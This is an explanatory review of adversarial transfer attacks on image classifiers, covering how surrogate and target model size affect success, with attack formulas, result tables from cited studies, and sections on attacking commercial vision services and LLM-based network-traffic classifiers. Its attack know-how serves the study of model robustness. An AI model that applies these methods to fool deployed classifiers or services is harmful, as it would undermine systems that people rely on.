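# Why surrogate and target capacity affect adversarial transferability

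## Transfer attacks and the three meanings of model capacity

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named these inputs and found that images built to fool one network also fooled a fair share of others, including some with a different number of layers and some trained on none of the same images. This is called transfer, and it lets an attacker target a system without access to it.

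The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model (many papers call it the source model), computes the perturbation on it, and then tries the perturbed input on the target, whose parameters they do not have. The benchmark for judging a transferred attack is the success of a white-box attack, which the attacker could run directly on the target if they had full access to it. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied a strict version, in which the attacker never queries the target and only collects training data of a similar kind. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reported that between a few percent and almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the surrogate, the target and the dataset. Some of this variation is associated with the size of the two models, though the measured effects of size are mixed.

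### Computing the perturbation

An attack is an optimization problem. Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss *J*, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label *y* a low probability. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adds a perturbation δ to the input *x* so as to raise the loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\; J(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

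The bound ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm. Under the max norm (p = ∞), the usual choice for images, no pixel may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm (p = 2), ε limits the overall length of δ, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others change very little. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept ε at or below 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, because people see changes of that size as faint noise, if at all.

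For a deep network the problem has no exact solution that anyone can compute cheaply, so attacks approximate it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss with its straight-line approximation around *x*. A linear function rises most, under a max-norm budget, when every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, supplies those directions, and the result is the one-step update, or fast gradient sign method:

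$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

In a linear model with *n* input pixels and weights of average magnitude *m*, the update shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only ε.

An invented example with three pixels shows how a transfer attack can fail on a vulnerable target. A linear surrogate scores an image with weights (2, 1, −3) and a linear target with weights (2, −1, −1), where a positive score means the correct class. The image (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) scores 0.5 on the surrogate and 0.3 on the target, so both are right. With ε = 0.1, the one-step attack on the surrogate lowers the two pixels with positive weights and raises the third, giving (0.5, 0.4, 0.5). The surrogate's score falls to −0.1, so it misclassifies the image. The target's score falls only to 0.1, so it is still correct, because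 lowering the middle pixel raises its score. A white-box attack on the target would have raised that pixel instead and brought the score to −0.1, so the target was vulnerable at this budget.

On a linear model one step is already the best possible attack, since the gradient is the same everywhere. On a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, and Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps, recomputing the gradient at each:

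$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big\}$$

The clipping operation moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. They set the step size α to 1 pixel value, and their rule gives 20 steps at ε = 16. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats the same procedure as projected gradient descent and restarts it from many random points within the budget. The local maxima it found were far apart but had very similar loss values. One surrogate can therefore have many perturbations that work about equally well against it, and the white-box problem does not determine which of them will transfer to another model.

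An iterative attack follows the surrogate's loss more closely than a one-step attack, but this does not always improve transfer. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) compared the two on ImageNet at ε = 15 in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. With VGG-13 as the surrogate, iteration raised transfer success from 58.8% to 90.7% on VGG-16, which has a similar architecture, but lowered it from 35.5% to 26.8% on ResNet-18, which has a different one. Iteration helped in most of the pairs they tested, and it helped most when surrogate and target had similar architectures. An effect of model size measured with one type of attack may therefore look different with the other.

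All of these attacks are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and changes the input to lower the loss for that label. Targeted attacks transfer much less often. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) built examples on each of five ImageNet networks and tested them on the other four, allowing a fairly large root-mean-square change of about 23 pixel values. Untargeted examples fooled the other networks between 61% and 95% of the time. Targeted examples produced the chosen label every time on the network they were built on, but only 0% to 4% of the time on the others. Rates that close to zero make an effect of model size hard to detect, which is a good reason to study size with untargeted attacks.

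### Measuring transfer

The transfer success rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that the target also gets wrong. For *N* examples, where *f* is the target and 1[·] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, Wu and colleagues write it as

$$100\times\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{adv})\neq y_i\big]$$

The targeted version replaces the condition with *f*(x) = the chosen label.

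The formula is misleading if the target already misclassified some of the original images. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues regularized one classifier so heavily that it misclassified 21.2% of the unmodified training images. Its error was 21.1% on adversarial versions of those images made on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The formula would count this as a transfer rate of about one in five, although the attack did not increase the classifier's error. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only on 100 images that all five of their networks classified correctly, and Wu and colleagues did the same on ImageNet with 5,000 images per experiment.

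Comparing surrogates also requires giving them the same perturbation budget. Szegedy and colleagues' attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so the perturbation size varies by surrogate. Examples from their heavily regularized classifier fooled a lightly regularized one 71.9% of the time, against 22.7% in the other direction, but they also had more than twice the average distortion (0.14 against 0.062 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1). The two rates don't separate the effect of the surrogate from the effect of the extra distortion. Demontis and colleagues instead maximize the loss within a fixed ε, which keeps surrogates comparable.

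Even a clean success rate depends on both how good the surrogate's perturbations are and how easy the target is to fool by any means. Suppose transferred examples fool targets A and B 40% of the time each, while a white-box attack with the same budget on the same images fools A 50% of the time and B 100% of the time. Dividing transferred by white-box success gives 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. The transferred examples therefore achieved most of the attainable success against A, where the main limit was A's own resistance, but less than half of it against B. If A were a large network and B a small one, the equal raw rates would make target size seem irrelevant, when in fact A's greater resistance had cancelled out the surrogate's better transfer to it.

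Demontis and colleagues relate this ratio, computed on the target's test error, to properties of the surrogate. The ratio can exceed one, so it is not a true percentage of a maximum. This happened in some of their poisoning experiments, where the attacker corrupts the training data instead of the test input, because a smoother surrogate led the search to a better solution than the target's own loss did. Computing the ratio requires white-box access to the target, so it is a laboratory measure. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of attacks on commercial image-recognition services, checked input-gradient size only on local models because the services do not expose their gradients.

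### Three things that "capacity" can mean

The simplest meaning of capacity is size, which can be measured by the number of parameters, the depth (number of layers) or the width (units or filters per layer) of the network. The choice of measure matters. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) varied the size of Inception v3, an image network, by multiplying the number of filters in every convolution by a factor ρ. The weights of a convolution connect the filters of one layer to those of the next, so ρ = 0.5 halves both and leaves about a quarter of the weights. Width is easy to scale this way, whereas the paper notes that adding depth changed many aspects of the architecture.

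Effective complexity is how irregular the learned function is, and it depends on training as well as model size. Demontis and colleagues use "model complexity" in nearly this sense, to mean a learning algorithm's capacity to fit its training data, which the algorithm's settings control. They warn that complexity is comparable only between models that use the same learning algorithm, a limit that later comparisons often ignore. One of the main settings is weight decay, a penalty on large weights added to the training loss. They trained two neural networks on handwritten 8s and 9s, one with no weight decay and one with a weight decay of 0.01, choosing the settings so that test accuracy stayed similar. The networks are the same size, with two hidden layers of 50 units and about 42,000 parameters each, but the one with weight decay has smaller input gradients and is harder to fool with a white-box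 attack.

Fit is how well the model does its task, usually measured by its accuracy on test images. Regularization can change fit along with complexity. Szegedy and colleagues trained linear digit classifiers with 7,850 parameters each, and test error rose from 7.4% to 9.4% to 20% as weight decay increased from 0.0001 to 0.01 to 1. An experiment that used only the least and most regularized classifiers as surrogates could not separate the effect of a simpler function from the effect of a less accurate one.

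Larger models often fit the data better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the ResNets that Wu and colleagues trained reached 92.4% test accuracy with 20 layers, 93.7% with 44 and 93.8% with 56. A difference in transfer between the 20-layer and 56-layer networks could therefore come from depth or from accuracy. Their fully connected digit networks come closer to isolating size, because all of them fit the training set perfectly and exceed 98% test accuracy, while the parameter count rises from about 0.65 million with two hidden layers of 500 units to 2.15 million with eight. The effective complexity of these networks can still differ. For ImageNet, Wu and colleagues plotted each surrogate's parameter count against its test error, which at least shows size and fit separately.

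Comparisons of published "small" and "large" models are harder to interpret, because the larger model tends to differ in architecture, training recipe and accuracy too. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tried to separate the effects of architecture, type of training and capacity. It collected 36 architectures, each with standard training and with adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs so that the model resists them), which makes 72 models and 5,184 possible pairings. For this analysis it used a subset of eight surrogates and sixteen targets. All of the surrogates are the smaller variants of their families, so the design can show how small surrogates fare against large targets but reveals much less about what happens when the surrogate grows.

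A surrogate's random weights also affect how well its attacks transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared surrogates that shared their architecture, training data and learning algorithm and differed only in their random weights. Even with 10,000 adversarial examples from each surrogate and 100 target models, the expected transfer rate differed noticeably between surrogates. Comparing one small network with one large network therefore gives weak evidence about the effect of size, no matter how many images the experiment uses.

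### Four proposed explanations

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why the size and complexity of the two models should affect transfer. The first is gradient alignment, the idea that a perturbation transfers to the extent that the input gradients of the surrogate and target point in the same direction. The cosine of the angle between the gradients measures this alignment, which *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) calls gradient similarity. The second is that an attack on a complex surrogate overfits by exploiting irregularities that no other model shares. Demontis and colleagues gauge this by loss variance, which is how much the surrogate's loss at a point varies when they retrain it on fresh data. The third, which *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists among the existing explanations, is that different models learn the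 same non-robust features. These are patterns in the data that predict the label on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. The fourth is that increasing a model's size changes how varied its features are and how much it shares them with other models, which in turn changes which perturbations transfer.

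## How transfer success changes with the size of each model

The sizes of the surrogate and the target can affect transfer for different reasons. Perturbations made on a larger surrogate may transfer less well, and a larger target may be less vulnerable to perturbations from any source. The most informative experiments change only one model's size and keep accuracy and architecture as constant as possible.

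### Deeper surrogates on small images

The nearest thing to a controlled test of depth uses handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 0, 2, 4 and 8 hidden layers of 500 units each. They built adversarial examples on each network with the one-step attack at ε = 40, on the pixel scale of 0 to 255, and tried them on the other three. The transfer success rates, in percent, were:

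| Surrogate | Parameters | Target: 0 hidden layers | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hidden layers | 8 thousand | – | 62.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| 2 layers | 0.65 million | 52.9 | – | 48.3 | 49.4 |
| 4 layers | 1.15 million | 47.3 | 43.1 | – | 44.8 |
| 8 layers | 2.15 million | 31.2 | 29.2 | 29.0 | – |

In this experiment, success fell for every target each time the surrogate got deeper. The network with no hidden layers fooled the others 63% to 64% of the time, and the eight-layer network did so 29% to 31% of the time. For any given surrogate, the target's depth changed the success rate by less than 5 points.

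The surrogate in the first row has no hidden layers, which makes it a linear classifier, so it almost certainly did not reach the 98% test accuracy that the paper reports for all its digit networks. Szegedy and colleagues' linear classifiers got at least 7.4% of test images wrong. If the linear surrogate here was similar, the least accurate model in the experiment produced the best perturbations, which strengthens the case for simple surrogates. Similar accuracy in the linear target would also explain why the first column is two to five points higher than the rest of each row. A linear target misclassifies some digits without any perturbation, and Wu and colleagues describe removing such images only for ImageNet, so these errors may have counted as successful attacks.

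The choice of attack probably also favoured the shallow surrogates. A single step works as well as several on a linear model, but it may use the perturbation budget less effectively on a deep network, whose gradient can change substantially over a move of 40 pixel values. An iterative attack might have narrowed the gap, but the digit results use only the one-step attack.

On CIFAR-10 the trend is weaker and has an exception. The experiment used the same one-step attack, now at ε = 10, with ResNets of 20, 44 and 56 layers as surrogates. Success against a DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of the layers before it, fell from 71.6% to 65.8% to 40.3% as the surrogate got deeper. Against ResNet-20, the 56-layer surrogate did better than the 44-layer one (66.2% versus 65.4%). The paper lists this as a counterexample, but a difference of 0.8 points is too small to mean much.

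ResNet-56 transferred to the DenseNet 25 points less often than ResNet-44 did. Accuracy cannot explain this gap, because the two surrogates have almost the same test accuracy. Perturbations from ResNet-56 still fooled ResNet-44 62.9% of the time, so they transferred much better within the ResNet family than outside it. However, the experiment trained only one network of each depth, and surrogates that differ only in their random weights also differ in how well they transfer. Part of the gap may therefore come from this particular ResNet-56 rather than from its depth.

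### Small and large surrogates on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Wu and colleagues used many pretrained surrogates to attack a single target, VGG-19. They left out VGG surrogates because sharing an architecture with the target would have hidden any effect of size. The strongest surrogates had low test error and few parameters, and success was much lower for surrogates with either high error or many parameters. The pattern was the same for other targets.

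The surrogates on that chart differ in design as well as in size and fit. Another ImageNet experiment in the paper allows comparisons inside a family of models, with two networks from each of three families. The number in a model's name counts its layers. ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 have about 12 and 45 million parameters in their standard versions, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 about 8 and 29 million, and VGG-13 and VGG-16 about 133 and 138 million. These are the transfer success rates, in percent, for the iterative attack with five steps at ε = 15:

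| Surrogate | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG-13 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | – | 43.4 | 58.0 | 51.7 | 49.2 | 35.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 57.2 | – | 41.6 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 43.2 |
| VGG-13 | 26.8 | 10.8 | – | 90.7 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| VGG-16 | 26.1 | 11.1 | 91.1 | – | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 63.8 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 57.8 | – | 73.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 56.3 | 54.6 | 56.0 | 55.9 | 78.5 | – |

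The fair test of surrogate size compares the two members of a family on the four targets outside it. ResNet-18 beat ResNet-101 on three of its four targets, by as much as 16 points on VGG-13. DenseNet-121 beat DenseNet-161 on three of its four, by smaller margins. ResNet-101 was the better surrogate only against DenseNet-161, and DenseNet-161 only against ResNet-101. These are just two cases, but a large surrogate may transfer better when the target is also large. The two VGG networks differ by only 4% in parameters and transferred about equally well.

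The type of attack affects this result somewhat. With the one-step attack, ResNet-18 beat ResNet-101 on all four outside targets, including DenseNet-161, where it led 30.0% to 28.7%. With the iterative attack, it trailed ResNet-101 by 7 points on DenseNet-161. In another experiment, which used 100 small steps, ResNet-34 beat ResNet-152 by about 6 points on both VGG-13 and VGG-19 but trailed it by 1 point on DenseNet-121.

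Wu and colleagues repeated that experiment with a modified attack that averages the gradient at each step over 20 copies of the image with random noise added, using the same total number of gradient computations. Success rose for both surrogates, and rose more for the larger one on all three targets. ResNet-152 now outperformed ResNet-34 on DenseNet-121, by 81.3% to 76.4%, and trailed it by only 2 to 4 points on the two VGG targets. Some of a large surrogate's disadvantage therefore depends on the attack, and averaging out local variation in the gradient reduces it.

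These results also show that which model is larger can depend on how size is measured. DenseNet-121 has nine times as many layers as VGG-13 but about a sixteenth of its parameters. Its adversarial examples fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, while VGG-13's fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 19.1%, but its table lists that as the result for the one-step attack.) The far better surrogate was therefore the smaller model by parameter count but the larger one by depth. A rule that deeper surrogates transfer worse fits the digit networks, whose depth and parameter count rise together, but it cannot hold across architectures.

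Sharing an architecture mattered more than size for the VGG networks. They were the worst surrogates against every ResNet and DenseNet in the table, with transfer rates between 11% and 27%, yet attacks transferred between them about 91% of the time. The two DenseNets also transferred best to each other, at 73.6% and 78.5%. The ResNets had no such advantage. ResNet-18 transferred better to either VGG network than to ResNet-101, and the best surrogate against ResNet-18 was DenseNet-121, not ResNet-101. An attacker therefore cannot predict how much a shared architecture will help from the model family alone.

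### When a surrogate is too weak

Outside the digit experiment, the smallest surrogate does not transfer best. Wu and colleagues also tried LeNet, a small early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, where it reached 76.9% test accuracy, against 92.4% for ResNet-20 and 94.2% for the DenseNet. With the iterative attack at ε = 10, adversarial examples made on LeNet fooled the other two models about 31% of the time. Those made on ResNet-20 fooled the DenseNet 85.9% of the time, and those made on the DenseNet fooled ResNet-20 92.9% of the time.

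Adversarial examples from ResNet-20 and the DenseNet succeeded against LeNet only about 25% of the time, and LeNet misclassifies 23.1% of test images even without an attack. If the success rate counts all test images, which is the natural reading since the paper mentions filtering only for ImageNet, the attacks added just two or three percentage points to LeNet's ordinary error. Hardly anything transferred to or from LeNet.

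The paper suggests that accurate models have similar class boundaries because they all approximate the same true boundary, while a model that has not learned the data well draws its boundary elsewhere. That would explain the LeNet result. It seems at odds with the result for the linear digit classifier, which was the best surrogate in its experiment despite being a poor fit by the standards of its task. The two results are compatible if a surrogate needs some minimum accuracy, beyond which simplicity helps. A linear model can classify most digits correctly, but sorting photographs into ten classes is much harder for LeNet.

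*Transfer Attacks Revisited* raises a similar objection to Demontis and colleagues' earlier evidence for simple surrogates. Their most complex surrogate was a two-layer network. When trained on the newer study's ten-class ImageNet data, that architecture reached about 15% test accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, so an attacker would be unlikely to choose it as a surrogate for that task.

Very poor fit in the surrogate clearly harms transfer, but above a minimum accuracy, further gains are a weak guide to transfer success. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* compared surrogates trained from scratch with surrogates pretrained on all of ImageNet. Pretraining raised surrogate accuracy by roughly 5%. With pretrained surrogates, the rate at which commercial services misclassified the adversarial images fell by 1.8 points on object classification but rose by 1 to 2 points on gender classification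 of faces.

### Surrogate depth against commercial services

In laboratory experiments, researchers usually know a good deal about the target, often including its training data. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* tested whether surrogate depth matters when they know much less. Its targets were four commercial services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, and the image-recognition services of Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. The surrogates were ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, each trained with and without pretraining on ordinary, augmented or adversarially perturbed images, for a total of 18 models. Nine attacks on each surrogate gave 162 combinations, and testing these on all four services gave 648 success rates.

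Each success rate was measured on the same 200 photographs from ten classes. The services return several labels with confidence scores, and their labels do not match ImageNet's, so the researchers had to define success for this setting. For each class, they collected by hand the labels that a service gives to ordinary images of that class. An attack succeeded if the service returned none of those labels above a confidence threshold, set at 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for the other two.

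A linear regression then estimated how much each choice adds to the success rate with the other choices held constant. Compared with ResNet-18, using ResNet-34 or ResNet-50 changed the rate by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The regression explained 89.9% of the variation with or without depth. Using the one-step attack instead of the baseline attack, which looks for a single perturbation to fit all images, added 7.3 points, and the choice of target service had an even larger effect.

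The results differed on the gender task, which had 486 success rates because Google's service does not classify gender. ResNet-50 surrogates lowered success by about 2 points relative to ResNet-18, whether the attack aimed to have women labeled as men or men labeled as women. ResNet-34 lowered it by about 1 point. The average success rate over all settings was only 6% to 7%, so a 2-point drop is nearly a third of it. The paper interprets the contrast between the tasks to mean that simpler surrogates help on simple tasks but not necessarily on complex ones. That remains a guess, because the comparison covers only two tasks, which also differ in their datasets and label schemes.

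In a follow-up on the object task, the researchers used the same surrogates to attack a local VGG-16 whose training they controlled. ResNet-34 transferred better than ResNet-18 (p = 0.028 in a paired test across attacks and pretraining choices) and ResNet-50 (p = 0.035). The researchers then attacked the commercial services again, using VGG surrogates with 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers. The success rate was 7.8 points higher with VGG-16 than with VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 differed from VGG-11 by less than 0.1 points. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* concludes from these results that transfer success peaks at an intermediate surrogate depth.

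The ResNet result fits that description reasonably well, but the VGG result does not look much like an optimum. If transfer success rose up to some depth and then fell, the surrogates with 13 or 19 layers should show intermediate values. Instead, VGG-16 stands out from three other depths that give the same result. Each depth seems to be represented by one pretrained network, so the simplest alternative is that this copy of VGG-16 happens to be a good surrogate for reasons unrelated to its depth. Testing several copies of each depth, trained from different random initial weights, would distinguish the two explanations. The firm result from the commercial services is that, on object classification, any effect of surrogate depth was small compared with the effect of the choice of attack.

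### Larger targets

The commercial services do not disclose the size of their models, so evidence on target size has to come from laboratory experiments. In the ImageNet experiment of Wu and colleagues, attacks from surrogates outside the target's family fooled the larger target in that family less often. Examples from VGG-13 fooled ResNet-18 26.8% of the time and ResNet-101 10.8%. The larger target had the lower rate in all 24 comparisons, which covered three families, four outside surrogates for each and two types of attack, though some margins were tiny (55.9% against 56.0% for the VGG pair attacked from DenseNet-161). On CIFAR-10, the deeper of two ResNet targets was also harder to fool from each ResNet surrogate. The noise-averaging attack produced small exceptions. It fooled the larger VGG-19 84.3% of the time and VGG-13 82.2% with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, and the rates were 72.6%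 and 71.1% with ResNet-152.

The target's size also determines which direction of attack is easier within a pair. ResNet-18's examples fooled ResNet-101 43.4% of the time, and ResNet-101's fooled ResNet-18 57.2% of the time. The rest of the table shows that the smaller network is usually the better surrogate, but it is also the easier target, and here the second effect is larger. The higher rate from ResNet-101 is therefore not evidence that larger networks make better surrogates. Transfer from the larger network to the smaller was also always easier in the DenseNet and VGG pairs, with both types of attack.

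On the digits, by contrast, attacks transferred better from the smaller network to the larger one. The two-layer network fooled the eight-layer one 49.4% of the time, against 29.2% in the other direction. Target depth had almost no effect there, so the outcome depended on the quality of the surrogate. The CIFAR-10 results were mixed. Attacks from ResNet-20 transferred better to ResNet-44 than the reverse (70.4% against 65.4%), but slightly worse to ResNet-56 than the reverse (64.0% against 66.2%).

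Wu and colleagues conclude from this asymmetry that similar decision boundaries, a common explanation for transfer, cannot by themselves explain why transfer differs between the two directions, because similarity is the same in both. A full explanation also needs a quantity that belongs to one model alone, such as how strongly the target reacts to a perturbation of a given size.

Raw transfer rates cannot separate the effect of target size on transfer from its effect on robustness in general. Mądry and colleagues had already found that larger networks resist white-box attacks better, so a large target might be harder to fool with transferred examples only because it is harder to fool with any attack. Dividing each transfer rate by the white-box success rate on the same target would help separate the two effects, but the ImageNet results don't include white-box rates.

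### Vision transformers and newer attacks

The networks discussed so far are convolutional, so their early layers process small neighbourhoods of pixels. Vision transformers, which are now standard targets too, cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with the others. *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 as surrogates against the same ten targets, five of which are wholly or partly transformers. It used six attacks at ε = 16, each of which averages the gradient over 21 randomly transformed copies of the image, such as stretched, rotated or rearranged ones.

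The table gives success rates in percent for two of the attacks. The paper's own attack stretches parts of the image and tilts the whole image. The other, an earlier attack called SID, changes the image's scale and position.

| Target | ResNet-18, own attack | ResNet-101, own attack | ResNet-18, SID | ResNet-101, SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.6 | 92.0 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 94.1 | 91.5 | 87.3 | 91.2 |
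| DenseNet-121 | 99.6 | 94.2 | 99.1 | 92.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 96.3 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 89.1 |
| Inception-v4 | 96.8 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 90.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.1 | 71.6 | 46.4 | 71.3 |
| PiT | 76.4 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 81.2 |
| Visformer | 89.9 | 87.3 | 74.9 | 86.7 |
| Swin | 90.0 | 86.5 | 76.9 | 85.7 |
| CaiT | 78.9 | 80.7 | 56.4 | 80.6 |

Neither surrogate size had a general advantage in this setting. Over all six attacks and ten targets, ResNet-101 was better than ResNet-18 in 32 of the 60 comparisons. With the paper's own attack, ResNet-18 was the better surrogate on seven of the ten targets, and the paper concludes that a deeper surrogate is not always better. With SID, ResNet-101 was better on seven. A larger target was not always harder to fool either, since both surrogates fooled Inception-v4 more often than the smaller Inception-v3 with every attack.

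Which surrogate transferred better depended partly on the target. ResNet-18 transferred better than ResNet-101 to DenseNet-121 and both Inception networks with every attack. ResNet-101 transferred better to ViT-B/16, PiT and CaiT with every attack, in some cases by more than 20 points. On the other four targets, the better surrogate depended on the attack. Smaller surrogates therefore don't always transfer better, and here the larger one did better against the targets whose design differs most from its own.

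ResNet-18's good results are also partly due to tuning. The researchers chose their attack's settings by testing with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, which gives it an advantage in the first two columns of results. When SID replaced the paper's own attack, ResNet-18's success rates fell by up to 23 points, while ResNet-101's changed by less than 2. SID and the other four attacks are therefore a fairer guide to the effect of surrogate size, and their results tend to favor ResNet-101.

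The same experiments include ViT-B/16, a network with about 87 million parameters, as a surrogate. With the paper's own attack, its examples fooled ResNet-18 85.1% of the time, against 69.1% in the other direction, and ViT-B/16 was the better surrogate of the two with all six attacks. In the white-box setting, the paper's attack succeeded on 100% of images for ResNet-18 and 98.6% for ViT-B/16. Dividing each transfer rate by the target's white-box rate gives 85.1/100 = 0.85 for transfer to ResNet-18 and 69.1/98.6 = 0.70 for transfer to ViT-B/16. The asymmetry remains after this correction, so the transformer's resistance to white-box attack cannot be the whole reason. However, white-box rates this close to 100% are a coarse measure of resistance, since two targets can both be fooled at ε = 16 even if a smaller perturbation would have been enough for one than for the other.

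With the paper's attack, ViT-B/16 was a much better surrogate than ResNet-18 when the targets were other transformers (89.3% versus 76.4% transfer success on PiT), but much worse when the target was ResNet-50 (80.4% versus 95.6%). ViT-B/16 is seven times the size of ResNet-18, so a larger surrogate can be better or worse depending on the target's family.

### Size comparisons outside image recognition

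Two studies of network traffic cover a wider range of model sizes, but they also change the type of model. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, attacked language models that read a description of a network connection, such as the number of bytes sent, and decide whether it is part of an intrusion. The attacker could change only the features that the sender controls. Li built the examples on three surrogates: logistic regression (a linear model), a small neural network, and XGBoost (which adds up many decision trees). Li tested them on eight combinations of dataset and language model, with two random seeds each.

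The average success rates were 50.5% for the linear surrogate, 50.1% for the trees and 49.6% for the neural network. With at most 83 input features and ten classes, the linear surrogate has well under a thousand parameters, while the target language models have between 7 and 14 billion. The averages were close, but the results differed widely between targets. Against one model the trees reached 59.4% and the linear surrogate 40.4%, and against another the linear surrogate led the trees by 42.2% to 30.3%. Each surrogate was the best one in two or three of the eight combinations. Because the surrogates are different kinds of model, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of making one model larger. It does show that a surrogate far simpler than its target can transfer as well on average as more complex surrogates.

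Li's results also include an exception to the pattern that larger targets are harder to fool. Examples built on the trees fooled the language models between 29% and 69% of the time, depending on the dataset, but fooled a neural network with three modest hidden layers only 1% to 22% of the time. The small network had the lower rate on all five datasets. Li attributes this to poor transfer from trees to neural networks, not to any special resistance in the small network. The effect of size was inconsistent within a single model family. Success against the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was higher than against the 14-billion version on one dataset (32.4% vs. 29.3%) and lower on two (74.2% vs. 77.3%, and 47.3% vs. 58.9%), with both versions fine-tuned on the task.

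In the second traffic study, attacks trained on the larger surrogate transferred better. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026), in *NetGuise*, trained a generator that pads and delays the first packets of a connection so that a censor's classifier mistakes blocked traffic for an allowed application. They trained one generator against FastFlow, a classifier based on a recurrent network, and another against UniNet, a transformer that they describe as having higher capacity. They then tested both on four classifiers in three network environments, and the one trained on UniNet did consistently better. In one environment it fooled a classifier called GGFAST 84.2% of the time, against 72.6% for the one trained on FastFlow. These are targeted attacks, and the generator learns from many connections instead of following the gradient for one input, so an irregular surrogate may hurt transfer less here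 than in an image attack. The two surrogates also differ in architecture, so size is only one possible explanation for the gap. Wu et al. suggest that architecture is the cause, because perturbations tuned to a recurrent network's short-range dependencies do not disturb a transformer that relates distant packets.

### Six observations to explain

The evidence leaves six observations that any explanation of size effects has to fit.

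1. Smaller surrogates often transfer better than larger ones of the same family. The effect is strong on digits with a one-step attack, and moderate between convolutional networks on ImageNet.
2. There are exceptions, and some of them follow a pattern. ResNet-101 beat ResNet-18 against ViT-B/16, PiT and CaiT with all six attacks, and attacks that average many gradients reduce or reverse the advantage of small surrogates. A few experiments find a middle depth best, on thin evidence.
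3. Transfer is asymmetric, and the easier direction varies. On digits it runs from the small network to the large one, and between members of an ImageNet family from the large one to the small.
4. Larger targets in a family are usually harder to fool. This held in all 24 comparisons on ImageNet with the one-step and five-step attacks, but attacks that average many gradients produced exceptions. The pattern did not appear on digits, and it was inconsistent among language models that classify traffic.
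5. Surrogates that fit the task very poorly transfer badly, however small they are. Once a surrogate is reasonably accurate, further accuracy does not reliably help.
6. Shared architecture can outweigh size. The VGG networks fooled each other about 91% of the time and other families at most 27% of the time, although the ResNets gained little from being attacked by one of their own.

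## Gradient alignment and the size of the target's gradient

Demontis and colleagues derived a formula that expresses the rise in the target's loss as the product of the perturbation budget, a property of the target alone, and a property of the surrogate-target pair. The formula bears on why some surrogates suit a target better than others and why the easier direction of transfer varies from pair to pair.

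### Deriving the formula

Let *g*ₛ be the surrogate's input gradient at the original image *x*, and *g*ₜ the target's. The first step replaces the target's loss *J*ₜ with its straight-line approximation around *x*:

$$J_t(x+\delta,\,y)\;\approx\; J_t(x,y)+\delta\cdot g_t$$

The dot product δ·*g*ₜ is the rise in loss that the perturbation causes. The attacker wants to make it as large as possible but does not know *g*ₜ, so the second step maximizes δ·*g*ₛ instead. Under a Euclidean budget, a vector of length ε has the largest dot product with *g*ₛ when it points in the same direction:

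$$\hat\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{g_s}{\|g_s\|_2}$$

The third step puts this perturbation into the target's approximate loss:

$$\Delta J_t=\varepsilon\,\frac{g_s\cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|_2}=\varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_2\cos\theta\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_2$$

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. The upper bound on the right is the white-box gain, which the attacker reaches when the gradients point the same way, so cos θ = 1.

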